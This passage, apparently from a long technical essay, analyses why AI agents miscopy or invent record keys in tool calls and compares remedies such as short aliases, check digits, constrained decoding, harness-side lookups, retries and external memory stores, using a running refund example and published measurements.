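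| It pays | `refund_order("order-1")` | `refund_order("#W5918302")` |

An alias must keep its meaning for as long as it stays in the context. Suppose Ana also asks about her chair, and a search returns the chair first and the toaster second. If the harness numbers every result from 1, "order-1" now means the chair, while the earlier messages still use it for the toaster. The agent could then refund $210 instead of $48. Verma's code prevents this by checking for an existing alias before creating one. Hale's code builds a new table for each request from a Python set, whose order can change between runs of the program. This is harmless for a single request, but in an agent an alias could change meaning from one request to the next.

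The saved note carries the same risk, because the next day's conversation may start with an empty table. If the note contained only "order-1", the harness might have given that name to another order by then. The harness should therefore save the real number in the note, or save the table along with it. The alias "order-1" is also better than "1", because a note contains other numbers, such as prices, that the harness should not translate.

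The table is outside the context, so compaction doesn't affect it, but the summary may leave out the alias. Verma suggests reminding the model every few turns which aliases are active and what they stand for.

Some aliases have to expire. Playwright's *Snapshots* describes a tool that lets agents control a web browser. The tool labels every element of a page with a reference such as "e5", which is valid until the page changes. If the agent uses an old reference that no longer exists, it gets an error with instructions to take a new snapshot. But references are unique only within one snapshot, so an old "e5" could in principle match a different button on the new page.

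### Tests of short and long keys

Hale tested aliasing on a counting task. Claude Haiku received 200 items belonging to 100 classes and had to list each class identifier once, with the names and number of its items. Each version ran twice:

| Identifiers in the prompt | Errors in run 1 | Errors in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UUIDs | 29 | 68 |
| Integers from the start | 7 | 5 |
| UUIDs replaced with integers, then translated back | 5 | 6 |

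Even the better UUID run had four times as many errors as the worst run with integers. But the totals combine misspelled identifiers, dropped identifiers and wrong counts, so they don't show how often the model miscopied an identifier. There were only two runs of each version, on one small model, and one UUID run had more than twice as many errors as the other. Hale also works for Boundary, which makes a toolkit for AI developers and is considering automatic aliasing as a feature.

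With 100 items in 50 classes, all three versions made only two to four errors. If every token had a fixed chance of going wrong, halving the list would have cut the UUID errors from about 48 to about 24. The much larger drop suggests a UUID is harder to copy when more UUIDs surround it, though chance could explain part of the drop. Claude Opus 4 scored 100% with integers and 80% with UUIDs, but Hale doesn't report how many runs those scores cover.

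An older test found a smaller effect. In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro had to find passages in a 128,000-token prompt or use them to answer questions. Labelling the passages with random letters and digits instead of consecutive numbers lowered its average score from 0.64 to 0.61. The score fell on eight of the 11 datasets, rose on two and stayed the same on one. Anthropic gives no figures for the benefit it reports for Claude, which was also in retrieval tasks, but says that even numbers counting up from 0 worked better than UUIDs.

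Newer models may gain less from aliases when the list is short. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked three models to label phrases in hospital discharge summaries with codes of up to 18 digits from SNOMED CT, a catalogue of medical terms. When the models supplied the codes themselves, 11 to 19% of the codes didn't exist. When the prompt included five candidates from a search for each phrase, GPT-5.2 wrote no non-existent codes, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one each, or about one in 30,000. Aliases would therefore have little to improve, although the count wouldn't include copying errors that produced another real code.

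Developers disagree about how common the problem is. In *Show HN*, pranshuchittora (2026) announced id-agent, a package that makes keys out of words, which started a discussion on the forum Hacker News. One developer wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often failed to repeat a UUID from a tool result, while another had never had the problem in hundreds of hours with Claude Code. A third saw errors fall at once after replacing UUIDs with placeholders like "id-1" for small, fast models, but none of the three gave figures.

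Some memory libraries use aliases because the model helps edit the store. MemoryPlugin's *How Memory Systems Break in Production* reports that a model asked which memories to merge or delete sometimes returns a UUID it never saw, or one already deleted during the same run. The library mem0 labels existing memories "0", "1", "2" and so on, then translates the labels in the model's answer back to UUIDs. Another library shows the model integers to avoid hallucinated UUIDs, according to its documentation (docs.rs, *Crate mem7_dedup*). Aliases don't stop the model from choosing a memory that has already been deleted, because the alias still translates to the old UUID.

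### How often a slip hits a real record

Short aliases make slips rarer, but they also make it more likely that a slip goes unnoticed. Suppose $n$ keys exist among $N$ possible strings. If a slip is equally likely to produce any of the wrong strings, the probability that it hits a real record is

$$\frac{n-1}{N-1} \approx \frac{n}{N}$$

The commonest kind of UUID, version 4, has 122 random bits, so $N = 2^{122} \approx 5.3 \times 10^{36}$. For a store with 100 records, the formats compare as follows:

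| Key format | Possible strings | Chance that a slip hits a real record | Slips in 100,000 copies | Slips that hit a real record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUID | $5.3 \times 10^{36}$ | about 2 in $10^{35}$ | 2,400 | 0 |
| Random four-digit number | 10,000 | 1% | 200 | 2 |
| Numbers 1 to 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

The slip counts again assume that the model copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time, and that a UUID takes 24 tokens, a four-digit number two, and a number up to 100 one. Numbering the records from 1 to 100 prevents about 96% of the slips, but any remaining slip that produces another number in that range reads or changes the wrong record without an error message. This may be worthwhile for `get_order`, since the agent can notice the wrong customer's name in the result. It is not worthwhile for `refund_order`, because 2,400 failed calls are better than 100 payments for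 the wrong order.

Verma argues that models are less likely to make up aliases like "ITEM-1" because these aliases are simple and predictable. That may be true, but if a model does make up a predictable alias, it is more likely to match a real item. A model that has seen ITEM-1 to ITEM-4 can easily guess ITEM-5.

Many systems have this problem even without aliases. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists identifiers that deployed tools show to agents, including sequential ticket and issue numbers.

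Aliasing can also limit the damage when an agent picks the wrong order. If the table contains only Ana's two orders, the agent cannot refund Tom's headphones by mistake. At worst, it would refund Ana's chair instead of her toaster.

### Why slips are not uniform

Real slips favour some strings over others. If $p(k')$ is the probability that a slip produces the string $k'$, and $S$ is the set of valid keys, the chance of hitting a wrong record is

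$$\sum_{k' \in S,\; k' \neq k} p(k')$$

where $k$ is the right key. One likely wrong key can make this sum far larger than $n/N$.

When language models guess numbers, they tend to pick the same few. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Models from five other families also picked certain numbers disproportionately often, including 73 and 47. An agent that has lost an alias hasn't been asked for a random number, so the numbers it picks most often may be different. But if it guesses repeatedly, it could hit the same wrong record each time.

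A model can make mistakes copying a key when similar strings are nearby. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying strings built from repeated blocks. The more exact repetitions a string contained, the less often the models copied it correctly. Wen and colleagues suspect that the models use a mechanism like induction heads, which can fail when passages repeat. The test strings were up to thousands of characters long and repetitive by design, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary keys.

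The same weakness could affect keys that begin alike. Version 7 UUIDs start with the time of creation, so records created together share their opening digits. In Python 3.14, a counter follows the time, and only the last 32 bits are generated randomly for each key. If the model switches to a neighbouring key partway through copying one, it writes a complete and valid UUID. The figure of 2 in $10^{35}$ doesn't cover such slips.

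The model can also choose the wrong entry before it starts copying. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how models answer questions about lists of pairs, such as "Ann loves pie". Swapping activations between two prompts was used to direct a model to the entry at a particular position. In the middle of a 20-entry list, the position signal was blurred, and many answers came from nearby entries. Replacing UUIDs with sequential numbers would not prevent this error, since the model would copy a neighbouring entry's number just as readily. The models also used the words in the entries to find the right one, which is a reason to show "toaster" next to "order-1".

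### Gaps, words and check digits

Leaving gaps between aliases makes more mistakes detectable. If the harness draws 100 four-digit aliases at random, a guess has a 1% chance of matching one, even if the model always guesses the same number. Gaps don't help when the model copies the alias of the wrong entry.

Meaningful names can help with that error. *PDMR* (2026) trained models to retrieve passages by writing their identifiers. The models' first answer was right 48.8% of the time with passage titles and 45.6% with random numbers. Those models had special training, so the benefit could differ for agents. Names also make a wrong choice easier for a person to spot, since `refund_order("office-chair")` looks wrong in a conversation about a toaster. But two toasters would need names like "toaster-1" and "toaster-2", which are easy to confuse.

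Random words are another option. According to the Hacker News discussion, an id-agent key takes 17 tokens and is almost as random as a UUID, which takes 18 tokens without its hyphens. An alias doesn't need that much randomness. Two words from a list of 4,096 give 16.8 million combinations, so a wrong pair chosen uniformly at random would match one of 100 aliases about six times in a million. It is unclear whether models copy words more accurately than digits. One developer in the discussion had seen weaker models make fewer mistakes with words, and another expected no difference, but neither posted measurements.

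A check digit is an extra digit computed from the others. One developer in the discussion suggested adding a checksum to keys after seeing models swap pairs of digits in long strings. The ten-digit ISBN, an older numbering system for books, uses a scheme that the shop could adapt. If $d_1$ to $d_7$ are the digits of the order number, the check digit $c$ must satisfy

$$8d_1 + 7d_2 + 6d_3 + 5d_4 + 4d_5 + 3d_6 + 2d_7 + c \equiv 0 \pmod{11}$$

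The total must be divisible by 11. An X stands for a check digit of 10. For Ana's order, #W5918302, the first seven terms add up to 165, which is $15 \times 11$, so $c = 0$. For Tom's order, #W5918320, they add up to 167, so $c = 9$.

Changing one digit changes the total by the digit's weight times the size of the change. Both are smaller than 11, which is prime, so the new total can't be divisible by 11. Swapping two unequal neighbours changes the total by the difference between them, which isn't divisible by 11 either. If the model swaps the last two digits of Ana's number but keeps her check digit, the total is 167, so the harness rejects the key. *Using ACL2 To Teach Students About Software Testing* (2022) found that the check-digit scheme for US bank routing numbers, by contrast, misses some swaps.

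If the model has started copying Tom's number by mistake, though, it will probably copy his check digit too, and the key will pass the check. A number made up at random passes about once in 11 tries.

A correct check digit doesn't prove that a key exists. *OpenCitations Meta* (2023), which describes a database of scholarly publications, notes that a researcher's ORCID identifier can have the right form and belong to nobody, so its software also checks with an online service that the ORCID exists. With an alias table, the harness can check existence directly, and the check digit only ensures that no two aliases are one simple typo apart. Check digits are more useful for keys that the harness can't look up, such as a parcel number in a courier's private database.

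## Allowing only keys that exist

An alias is easier to copy than a UUID, but the model can still write one that isn't in the table. A stricter remedy is to accept only keys that exist. Suppose Ana's agent has lost her order number again and is about to write #W5918274. A developer can intervene at three points:

| Point of enforcement | How it works | What happens to #W5918274 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | An enum lists the permitted order numbers | The model reads the list and is less likely to write it |
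| Decoding | A program blocks every token that would lead away from a permitted key | The model can't write it |
| Harness | A program looks up the finished key before running the call | The model writes it and gets an error |

An enum for `refund_order` could be as short as `"enum": ["#W5918302", "#W7046129"]`. By itself, the enum only adds text to the model's context. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, Claude's arguments are guaranteed to match the definition only if the developer also sets `strict: true`, which turns on constrained decoding. OpenAI uses the same setting.

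### Masking the tokens of a key

Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding leaves the model unchanged and adds a program that checks each token to see whether the text so far would still satisfy the constraint with that token added. The program then sets the probability of every failing token to zero and draws the next token from the rest, as *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes.

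When the constraint is a list of keys, the program can store them as a prefix tree, in which keys that begin alike share a path. With one digit to a token, the shop's three orders make this tree:

```
#W ─┬─ 5 9 1 8 3 ─┬─ 0 2    Ana's toaster
    │             └─ 2 0    Tom's headphones
    └─ 7 0 4 6 1 2 9        Ana's office chair
```

Zheng and colleagues use such a tree in SCG-MEM, their memory system for agents. If $y_{<t}$ is the part of the key already written and $c$ is the context, the masked probability of the next token is

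$$P_S(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c) = \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c) \cdot I_S(y_{<t}\, y_t)}{Z(y_{<t})}$$

Here $I_S$ is 1 if some key in the set $S$ begins with the string so far, and 0 otherwise. $Z$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The formula ensures only that the string is the beginning of a real key. The program must also let the model stop only where a key ends, or the model could stop partway through one, at "#W591".

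The model chooses only where the tree branches. Once it has written "#W7", the other six digits of the chair's number follow automatically, so it can't miscopy them. It can still take the wrong branch after "#W59183" and refund Tom's headphones.

SCG-MEM's keys are keywords from past conversations. The tree grows only when no existing keyword fits a new message. The system then lifts the mask so that the model can write new ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest detecting a poor fit by a special "unknown" token or by high perplexity, which means that the model assigns low probability to the permitted text. They mention a validation step for new keywords but don't describe it. Without a good one, the tree could acquire both "toaster refund" and "refund for toaster", and a later search under one keyword might miss what the system saved under the other.

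### What the mask hides

Now suppose Ana wants to return her chair, order #W7046129, and the shop has a fourth order, #W7046853, from a customer named Lena Park. The permitted list covers every order in the shop. The model has written "#W7046" and gives the next digit a probability of 0.60 for "4", 0.30 for "8" and 0.05 for "1", with the last 0.05 spread over other tokens. Only "8" and "1" lead to real orders, so

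$$Z = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, \qquad P_S(8) = \frac{0.30}{0.35} \approx 0.86, \qquad P_S(1) = \frac{0.05}{0.35} \approx 0.14$$

The finished key will be valid. But the model had put 65% of its probability on tokens that lead to no order, which was a good sign that it didn't have the right number. Dividing by $Z$ removes that sign, so the harness receives a normal-looking refund call, most likely for Lena's order.

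A developer who runs the model directly could record $Z$ and have the agent ask Ana whenever $Z$ is low. Zheng and colleagues use a related signal, perplexity, to decide when to create a keyword, but not when to abandon a look-up.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't make the right answer less likely, provided that the permitted set contains it and the prompt and any prior reasoning stay the same. If $k^*$ is the right key, its probability after masking is

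$$P_S(k^*) = \frac{P(k^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

where $Z_t$ is the value of $Z$ at each step on the way to $k^*$. No $Z_t$ is greater than one, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged.

The same division also raises the probability of wrong keys that exist. To continue the example, suppose that the model would complete the chair's number correctly 90% of the time after a "1", but would complete Lena's number only 1% of the time after an "8":

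| Result | Model writes freely | Mask on each digit | Free writing, repeated until the order exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's chair | 4.5% | 14% | 94% |
| Lena's order | 0.3% | 86% | 6% |
| No such order | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |

As the proof requires, masking makes the right refund more likely, but it also turns most of the harmless errors into payments to Lena. The last column shows that the mask is part of the cause. It commits the model to "8" before the later digits can make that choice less likely, while a program that discards whole keys uses every digit. However, that program would need about 21 attempts on average, and the probabilities assumed here make the gap between the two methods unusually wide. A search that keeps several partial keys and ranks them by the model's original probabilities could narrow the gap.

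### Valid but wrong

The main argument for constrained decoding is that it makes invented keys impossible. Every token has to continue a key in the list, and the key can end only where a listed key ends. This holds for any model and any prompt, a guarantee that instructions can't provide. But it guarantees only that the key exists, and a model that would have invented a key may now choose the wrong one from the list.

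Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, measured what they turn into. In one of their tests, models sorted bank customers' messages into more than 70 categories. The prompt listed all the categories and was the same with and without the mask. Subtracting the share of right answers from the share of valid ones gives the share that were valid but wrong:

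| Model | Right, no mask | Valid but wrong, no mask | Invalid, no mask | Right, with mask | Valid but wrong, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.8% | 1.8% | 93.4% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 48.4% | 30.0% | 21.6% | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| Gemma3 12B | 71.6% | 28.2% | 0.2% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

For Qwen3-1.7B, the mask turned about a fifth of the invalid answers into right ones and the rest into valid but wrong ones. This is worthwhile if an invalid answer is useless anyway, as in sorting messages, but not for refunds, where an invalid key only makes a look-up fail and a wrong valid key costs $95. Gemma3 12B almost never wrote an invalid category, so the mask made little difference. All three models are small, and the strongest current models probably resemble Gemma more than Qwen when the list is in the prompt.

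The mask sometimes lowered accuracy. On another set, with 150 categories, Gemma3's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 83.0%. This doesn't contradict the proof, because Xu and Bouyarmane accepted approximate matches when the model wrote freely, whereas the mask allows only the exact spelling of a category. If a model would normally write a key with a space or capital letter that the list lacks, the mask forces it to use a spelling it was less likely to produce.

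The longest list tested for accuracy was the full set of 74,719 US diagnosis codes. With the mask, every answer was a real code, but all the answers were wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models of up to 27 billion parameters and found that, with the same prompt and answer format, accuracy was consistently as high or higher with format constraints than without them. They attribute most of the reasoning losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts and answer formats. A constraint on a key is also mild, because the model can reason freely before it starts the call. In Xu and Bouyarmane's bank test, reasoning first raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy with the mask from 24.8% to 37.8%, but lowered Mistral's from 53.4% to 47.0%.

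### SCG-MEM's results

Zheng and colleagues tested SCG-MEM on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations that average 9,000 tokens and span up to 35 sessions. To answer a question, SCG-MEM generates several keywords under the mask, adds keywords that have appeared alongside them, and gives the model the conversation passages stored under these keywords. The F1 scores below range from 0 to 100 and are lower when an answer leaves out correct content or includes anything else. Multi-hop questions require information from more than one session.

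| Model | Average, A-MEM | Average, SCG-MEM | Multi-hop, A-MEM | Multi-hop, SCG-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.05 | 37.89 | 18.23 | 20.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.33 | 41.48 | 12.57 | 28.49 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.05 | 44.68 | 19.06 | 36.66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.50 | 40.80 | 17.44 | 20.16 |

A-MEM, the strongest of the five systems compared with SCG-MEM, finds its first notes by similarity search. SCG-MEM did better than A-MEM with every model, but its lead on multi-hop questions ranged from under two points to almost 18. Zheng and colleagues give no margins of error. Their table lists identical scores for another system, ReadAgent, with two models in all ten columns. This looks like a copying mistake, but it doesn't affect the comparison with A-MEM.

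In a test of how much the constraint contributes, removing it from the Qwen2.5 3B version lowered the multi-hop score from 28.49 to 17.23 and the scores for the other kinds of question by 17 to 21%. Without the constraint, the system never looks up the keywords that the model writes. It joins them into one string and runs a similarity search for the nearest keywords in the store. This search can return only keywords that exist, so both versions have a structural hallucination rate of zero. The 11-point drop in the multi-hop score therefore reflects a difference in how well the two versions choose among real keys.

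That result is still useful, because it suggests that a model generating keywords under a mask picks better ones than a similarity search does. But the paper doesn't report how often the model would have written a keyword that isn't in the store. Letting the model write keywords freely and looking them up by exact match would have measured that.

The result may not carry over to order numbers. Keywords have meanings, so if the mask rules out "kitchen appliance", a model can use the related keyword "toaster" instead. But it can identify "#W5918302" as the toaster's order only if the context links the two.

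### An option for "none of these"

The mask applies only once the model has begun a call. Before that, the agent can still decide to ask Ana for her order number, unless the harness forces it to call a tool. Inside the call, it has to give an existing order number, even if none is the right one.

The remedy is to add a value that means "none of these". OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* requires the model to fill in every parameter, but lets developers allow `null`, the standard empty value. The harness can then treat `refund_order(null)` as a signal to ask the customer. The model has to choose `null` at the start of the argument, because once it has written "#W", only order numbers are allowed, however improbable. It is unclear how often models would choose `null`, and the many guesses in tests with missing parameters suggest that the tool's description should explain when to use it.

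The same problem arises when the list is out of date. Nguyen and colleagues' proof does not apply if the permitted set excludes the right answer, because masking then gives that answer zero probability. If the harness built its list before Ana ordered a kettle, the agent can refund only her toaster or her chair. With free writing, the agent could have copied the kettle's number from her message. An old list can also contain stale keys, which the mask will allow. Verma points out that an enum has to be rebuilt at every turn, and gives this as a reason to prefer aliases in long conversations.

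Developers can also leave out real keys on purpose. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, uses a prefix tree to exclude items that are too old to recommend. A list of only Ana's orders would protect Lena and Tom, as would an alias table limited to her orders.

### Long lists and provider limits

Masking requires access to the model's token probabilities, so Zheng and colleagues ran open models on their own computers. Developers who use a model through a company's web service have to rely on the service's strict mode, which has limits.

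OpenAI allows 1,000 enum values in one schema, the formal description of a tool's parameters. If a single enum has more than 250 values, they can't exceed 15,000 characters in total. The 1,000 nine-character order numbers in *τ-bench* would just fit, but an enum could hold only 416 UUIDs, which have 36 characters each. These limits change; an error message in *500 Enums Limitation in Structured Output*, a post on OpenAI's forum, gives an earlier maximum of 500 values.

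Anthropic's *Structured outputs* sets no maximum number of enum values. It allows up to 20 strict tools per request and up to 16 parameters that accept more than one type, such as a string or `null`. Anthropic also rejects schemas that are too complex and stops preparing a schema after 180 seconds. Google's limit is less clear. In *Error with too many enums in structured output*, a developer reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, accepted a list of three values but rejected one of about 100.

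Restricting a model to a long list of keys can be fast. Xu and Bouyarmane, of Amazon, prepared a list of 100,000 values in 67 milliseconds, while XGrammar, a widely used open-source program, took 2.7 seconds. Their method works out in advance which tokens are allowed at each point in the tree, so a longer list adds almost no time per token.

Changing the list of orders also creates a new schema, and the first request with a new schema is slower. Anthropic keeps a prepared schema for only 24 hours after its last use. It also tells developers not to put health information in enum values, because it stores schemas with less protection than messages. Aliases would help with both problems, because a list from "order-1" to "order-5" could stay the same for every customer and would reveal nothing about them. The harness would still have to reject "order-5" for a customer with only two orders.

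Another way to avoid a long list is to permit only strings that are already in the context. *RecaLLM* (2026) does this while the model recalls text from its input. The recalled text may start at any position in the context. After each token, the program keeps only the positions that still match and permits only the tokens that follow them. It does this on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, so it adds almost no delay.

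This method is meant to prevent miscopied values. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to find the value for key 2880 in a long table. It identified the right key but wrote "aNdVypRo8F" instead of "oWI076j0H4", and it made the same mistake when the prompt repeated the start of the correct row. A mask would have blocked any value that wasn't in the table, but it would still let the model copy a value from another row or repeat a customer's typo.

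### Checking the finished key

The harness can look up a key after the model writes it and before the call runs. This works with any model and needs no token probabilities. The number of valid keys hardly matters, because a database can check one key against a million orders almost instantly.

The check is still useful in strict mode. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that a refusal or an output that reaches its length limit may not match the schema. Claude may also change the capitalisation of an enum value, so a harness should ignore case when it compares keys, and a developer should avoid keys that differ only in case.

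The comparison otherwise has to be exact. *Making Rails Global IDs safer* describes an agent for Tarkhanov's invoicing program, which is built with the web framework Rails. The agent had to identify an invoice by its database number but gave a UUID instead. The look-up should have failed, but Rails accepts web addresses like "761-amazing-post-title" by reading only the number at the front. In Tarkhanov's example, it therefore reads a UUID beginning "22ecb3fd" as 22 and fetches invoice 22. That invoice could belong to another user, because this kind of look-up doesn't check who owns the record.

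Tarkhanov's solution is to reject anything that isn't purely digits and to search only the current user's records. He also recommends signed identifiers, which include a code computed from the identifier and a secret that the model never sees. A model has practically no chance of inventing a valid one. His example is over 170 characters long, so a model is more likely to miscopy it than to miscopy a UUID, but checking the signature would reveal the mistake.

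### Feedback and retries

When a check fails, the harness can send the model the reason and let it try again. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that does this in a simulation before the agent uses any real tools. Fixed rules check the tool's name and the type and permitted values of each argument. A language model then looks for arguments that pass the rules but don't make sense, such as "Apple Inc." where the tool needs the stock symbol AAPL.

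The fixed rules caught every error of form. The language model caught 63 to 71% of the errors of meaning, depending on the model used, and the system rejected no correct arguments. On simple tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 92.25% with no retries to 96.50% with up to three, and most of the gain came from the first retry. The average time per task rose from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the cost from 1.0 to 2.6 cents.

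The whole system produces these gains, and checking arguments contributes only a small part of them. On longer tasks, accuracy was 72.0% with the full system, 70.5% without the argument checks, and 61.5% without feedback on whether the task was complete. The figures also don't separate keys from other arguments.

A simulation also can't tell whether an order exists, because it doesn't have the shop's records. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the look-up tools in *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*, on the benchmark's real database and simulated only the tools that change something. A shop could do the same by running `get_order` on each order number before it allows `refund_order`.

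Checking and retrying takes one more request to the model per failure than a mask does, but it reveals when the agent has tried to use a key that doesn't exist. A mask hides this. If the agent writes #W5918274 and no such order exists, it probably doesn't have the number, and the harness can prompt it to ask Ana.

The benefit disappears if the agent guesses again. In a shop with a million orders and seven-digit order numbers, a random guess matches a real order one time in ten, so an agent that guesses once and retries three times has a 34% chance ($1 - 0.9^4$) of finding somebody's order. If the harness accepts only Ana's two orders, the chance is less than one in a million.

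## Storing keys and values outside the context

A harness can reject #W5918274, but rejecting it doesn't produce #W5918302. If the summary of the conversation left out Ana's order number, the agent has to get it from Ana or from a store outside the context. The case for such a store runs as follows:

1. Agents invent keys partly because the real ones have left the context.
2. A store outside the context keeps the keys exactly.
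3. The agent can fetch a key from the store when it needs one.
4. So an agent with a store invents fewer keys.

Much research on agent memory has a different aim. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that the main benchmarks consist of questions about long conversations, whereas a working agent has to remember a customer's ID or an agreed refund to make the right tool call.

### Does a lost key lead to an invented one?

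Compaction is likely to lose some keys, because it selects what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. *KVMem* (2026) puts this formally. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be two conversations that differ only in Ana's order number, and let $C$ be the compaction step. If the summary mentions only a refund for a cracked toaster, then

$$H_1 \neq H_2 \quad \text{but} \quad C(H_1) = C(H_2)$$

and no model, however capable, can tell from the summary which number was hers. A longer summary lowers the risk but takes up more of the context.

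The model may still not make up a number. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to 3,000, then asked for specific facts. Claude answered 40% of the questions correctly and replied to the other 60% that it didn't have the information. It invented nothing. In terms of $m \times g$, the value was missing in 60% of cases and the model never guessed. (The true loss was probably far greater than 60%. At their original length, only about 54 of the 2,000 facts would fit in 3,000 characters, so the questions seem to have favoured facts that the summary kept.)

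A model can admit ignorance more easily in a chat than in a tool call, because a tool like `refund_order` accepts only an order number. In Liu and Han's paired requests, even the most cautious model acted on 22% of the requests that were missing information.

A model may also fail to notice that it has lost something. Zahn and Chana put 20 unusual rules, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, into an 88-turn conversation about a software project. 91% of the rules remained after one round of compaction, and 46% after three. The model went on working confidently and broke the rules it had lost. No question had drawn attention to the missing rules, as a required argument does when an order number is missing.

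A model that loses a key may therefore invent one, but whether it does depends on the model and the tool. An external store also cannot help if the key never reached the agent or the harness, since neither could have saved it.

### The regress objection

A store returns exactly the characters that went into it, but fetching them is harder because the agent needs the name of the note, as in `read("refund-ruiz")`. An agent that has lost the order number may have lost that name as well. If it makes up a name, it commits what Zheng and colleagues call a structural hallucination, and external memory has only moved the problem from order numbers to the names of notes.

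The new key can be much easier to write than the old one, however. The model can rebuild "refund-ruiz" from the words "refund" and "Ruiz", which are in the summary, while nothing in the summary leads to #W5918302. But the name has to match exactly. Suppose the model chooses the name $n$ with probability $p_n$ when it saves the note, and chooses again with the same probabilities when it wants to read it. The two names agree with probability

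$$\sum_n p_n^2$$

If the model chooses "refund-ruiz" 60% of the time, "ruiz-refund" 30% and "toaster-ruiz" 10%, and chooses independently when saving and retrieving a note, the probability that the two names match is $0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46$. Although all three names are sensible, the agent would fail to find its own note more than half the time. A naming rule in the harness's instructions, such as "refund-" followed by the surname, would bring the probability of a match close to one.

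Finding the note is only one of the steps that have to work. Let $s$ be the share of missing keys that are in the store, $f$ the share of those that the agent tries to fetch, and $r$ the share of attempts that reach the right note. If the agent guesses as often as before whenever one of these steps fails, then

$$\text{rate of invented keys} \approx m \times (1 - s f r) \times g$$

In the earlier hypothetical example, keys are missing for 2% of calls and the model guesses in half of those, so it guesses in 1% of all calls. If $s$ and $f$ are both 0.9, an $r$ of 0.46 lowers that rate only to 0.63%, while an $r$ of 0.95 lowers it to 0.23%.

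The regress ends at any name that the agent can't lose. Instructions and tool definitions survive compaction, so a name or a search tool that appears there is always available. Several designs make use of this:

| Design | How Ana's agent proceeds | What the model must still write exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the keys | `list()`, then `read("refund-ruiz")` | the memory key, copied from the list, and the order number |
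| Files in folders | views `/memories`, then opens `/memories/refund.md` | the path, copied from the listing, and the order number |
| Search by meaning | `search("Ana Ruiz, cracked toaster")` | the order number |
| Index in every prompt | sees "refund-ruiz: toaster, waiting for Ana's answer", then calls `read("refund-ruiz")` | the memory key, copied from the index, and the order number |
| Reference held by the harness | `refund_order(order.id)`, where `order` is a variable | the variable's name |

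In the first four designs, the order number returns to the context and the model has to copy it into the refund call. Storing the number can keep the model from inventing one, but the model can still miscopy it.

### MemGPT and paging

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of moving text between the context and a store. The idea came from operating systems, which let programs use more memory than a computer has by moving blocks of data between main memory and disk. MemGPT treats the context window as main memory and databases as the disk. The system later became the Letta platform. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) calls MemGPT the foundational work in this line of research.

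MemGPT works as follows:

1. The harness saves every message to a database as it arrives.
2. When the prompt fills about 70% of the window, the harness inserts a warning. The model can then copy important details into a block of notes that stays in the prompt, or into a second database.
3. When the window is full, the harness removes a batch of older messages, such as half a window's worth, and updates a running summary of everything removed so far.
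4. The model can search the databases and bring old messages back into the prompt.

Ana's message is therefore in the database even if the model itself never saved her order number. This brings $s$ close to one, but every later step depends on the model.

The analogy with operating systems is weakest at this point. When an ordinary program tries to use a page that isn't in main memory, a page fault interrupts it and the operating system fetches the page, so the program can't continue with a guess. Packer and colleagues describe MemGPT's memory edits and retrieval as "entirely self-directed", so a model that doesn't detect that an order number is missing never looks for it. They also saw the model stop paging through search results before the end. For one chat test, they instructed MemGPT to answer questions with a "best guess" from its memory. That instruction would be unsuitable for an agent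 that pays refunds.

A shop could build something closer to a page fault. If the agent calls `refund_order` with a number that isn't in its context, the harness could stop the call, search the saved messages for Ana's order numbers and return them with the error. The agent would then get the right numbers when it tried to guess, without needing to remember that the database exists.

### Listing the keys, and files in folders

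A call to `list()` takes no key, so it ends the regress as long as the agent makes the call. Anthropic's *Memory tool* makes that call more likely. It gives Claude a folder named `/memories`, and whenever a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic adds an instruction to view that folder before doing anything else. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help with a customer's complaint. Claude views the folder, finds a file of customer service guidelines and another of refund policies, and opens the guidelines.

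Claude still has to choose the right file and copy its path. When there are only a few short names, both are easier than recalling a name with nothing to copy from. If Claude writes a path that doesn't exist, the recommended response is an error message asking for a valid path. That message doesn't list the valid paths, but developers could write their own message that does.

The developer's program carries out each file operation, so it can give every customer a separate folder and present it to the model as `/memories`. When Ana's agent opens `/memories/refund.md`, the program fills in Ana's part of the real path. The model can't open another customer's note even if it guesses, because it never writes the customer's name. Separate folders also keep each list of notes short. If a shop with a million orders kept all its notes in one folder, listing them would be as impractical as listing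 the orders.

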